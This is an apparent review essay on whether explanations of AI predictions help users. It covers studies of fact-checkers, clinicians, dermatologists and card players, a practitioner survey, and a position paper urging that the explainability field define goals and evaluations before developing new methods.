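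*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people used 73% of the AI's correct predictions and 36% of its incorrect ones. The rate for incorrect predictions varied only from 32% to 39% between the three explanation conditions. Participants found the source documents more useful than anything else they were shown, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that people who knew nothing about a claim rated explanations of the verdict as more useful than no explanation. Participants' familiarity with a claim had no detectable effect on how often they agreed with the AI.

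Users can also rely on AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied experts in competitive question answering. The experts missed useful help from an AI in 3.9% of opportunities, while it misled them in 1.7%. For such users, an explanation that only encourages caution could do more harm than good.

### Clinicians' opinions and their diagnoses

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The results were much better for clinicians' opinions of the explanations than for whether the explanations stopped them from accepting wrong predictions.

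| What the study measured | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 25 of 33 |
| Trust | 24 of 33 |
| Usefulness for clinical work | 20 of 22 |
| Quality of decisions | 23 of 34 |
| Safety | 2 of 6 |

The figure for decisions probably overstates the benefit of explanations, because some studies compared explained AI with no AI. In one that the review counts as positive, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The 0.8-point gain from heatmaps was not significant, and 31% of the changes they prompted were wrong. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy. Heatmaps also did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions among 92 radiologists, although researchers had designed those heatmaps by hand.

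Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations based on examples, such as an altered scan that would have received the opposite diagnosis. Their strongest evidence is an experiment with 118 people, in which these altered images scored better than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on examples or rules often made non-experts rely more on an AI even when it was wrong. The participants' higher trust therefore isn't necessarily a benefit.

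Some explanations help specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared how accurately 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma using AI with and without explanations. Their accuracy, averaged over cancerous and harmless cases, was 79.9% without explanations and 82.7% with them (p = 0.013). Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

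*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies, one with 12 dermatology clinicians and one with 104 people playing blackjack. Both tested models that first predict familiar concepts, such as the total value of a hand of cards, then use them to make a decision. Concept explanations increased agreement with the model but did not significantly improve accuracy. Only the blackjack study included a group without explanations, so the experiments can't show whether clinicians benefited more than card players.

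### Explanations at work

Evidence from everyday work is scarce. Only four of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review tested explanations prospectively in clinical practice. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19, but did not change their diagnoses. Another found that diagnoses improved significantly across three medical centres. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports that Zhongshan Hospital deployed a system in December 2022 that recommends insulin doses and explains them. Deployment alone doesn't show that the explanations improve treatment.

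Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanations in a recent project. The most common goals were finding patterns in data (59%), increasing trust (59%) and debugging (53%). Only three people mentioned complying with regulations.

About three quarters of respondents said the methods had helped at least moderately. Yet 44% hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% hadn't evaluated whether theirs were correct. Their reasons for choosing a method included ease of use or good documentation (53%), popularity (47%) and rigorous research (29%). Some 38% had found it difficult to fit explanations into existing workflows. The survey provides little evidence about companies, because 71% of respondents worked in academia and only six people worked in industry.

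### Should definitions come before new methods?

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence real workflows, and that yet more methods won't solve this. They want researchers to prioritise four things:

- **Definitions:** what an explanation is for and who will use it.
- **Properties:** what must be true of it, such as faithfulness, for that use.
- **Evaluation:** whether it improves performance on the intended task.
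- **Applications:** what the user can do in response, such as correcting the model.

These depend on one another. For example, without a stated purpose, nobody can say which properties matter or what a test should measure. The researchers argue that the field should have set clear goals before developing methods.

Their main evidence is an analysis of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, while only 11% contained a formal definition of explainability and 11% included a user study. They checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22.

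These figures support the complaint about priorities better than the claim about workflows. In the same analysis, 76% of the papers reported some concrete benefit, such as debugging a model or improving its performance, though this records only what the papers claimed. The sample is also broader than the argument, which is about post-hoc explanation. About half of the papers were mainly about models designed to be interpretable, and only a quarter were mainly about post-hoc explanations of black-box models.

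Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the case for continuing to develop methods. Existing methods may be too flawed to build on, in which case researchers should look for better ones. Experiments with new methods can help practitioners sooner than theory can. In deep learning, successful methods came before the theory that tried to explain them.

They reply that foundations can be goals and tests for future methods instead of theorems about today's. They also argue that deep learning could advance without much theory because everyone could see prediction accuracy improving, whereas explanation research has no comparable sign of progress.

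User studies can provide such a sign for particular tasks. Cohen and colleagues could measure a gain of 24 points on the LSAT without first settling what an explanation is, because each question had a known answer. This supports continued work on explanation methods, as long as researchers test them on the tasks users need to do. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't call for a pause in this work either.

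They also propose checking whether an automated metric predicts how well people perform a particular task, which takes less work than running a user study for every new method. For the skin model, a faithfulness score would pass this check if explanations with higher scores helped people catch more of the model's mistakes. Since doctors and lay people responded so differently to the same kinds of explanation, researchers would have to check the score separately for each group.
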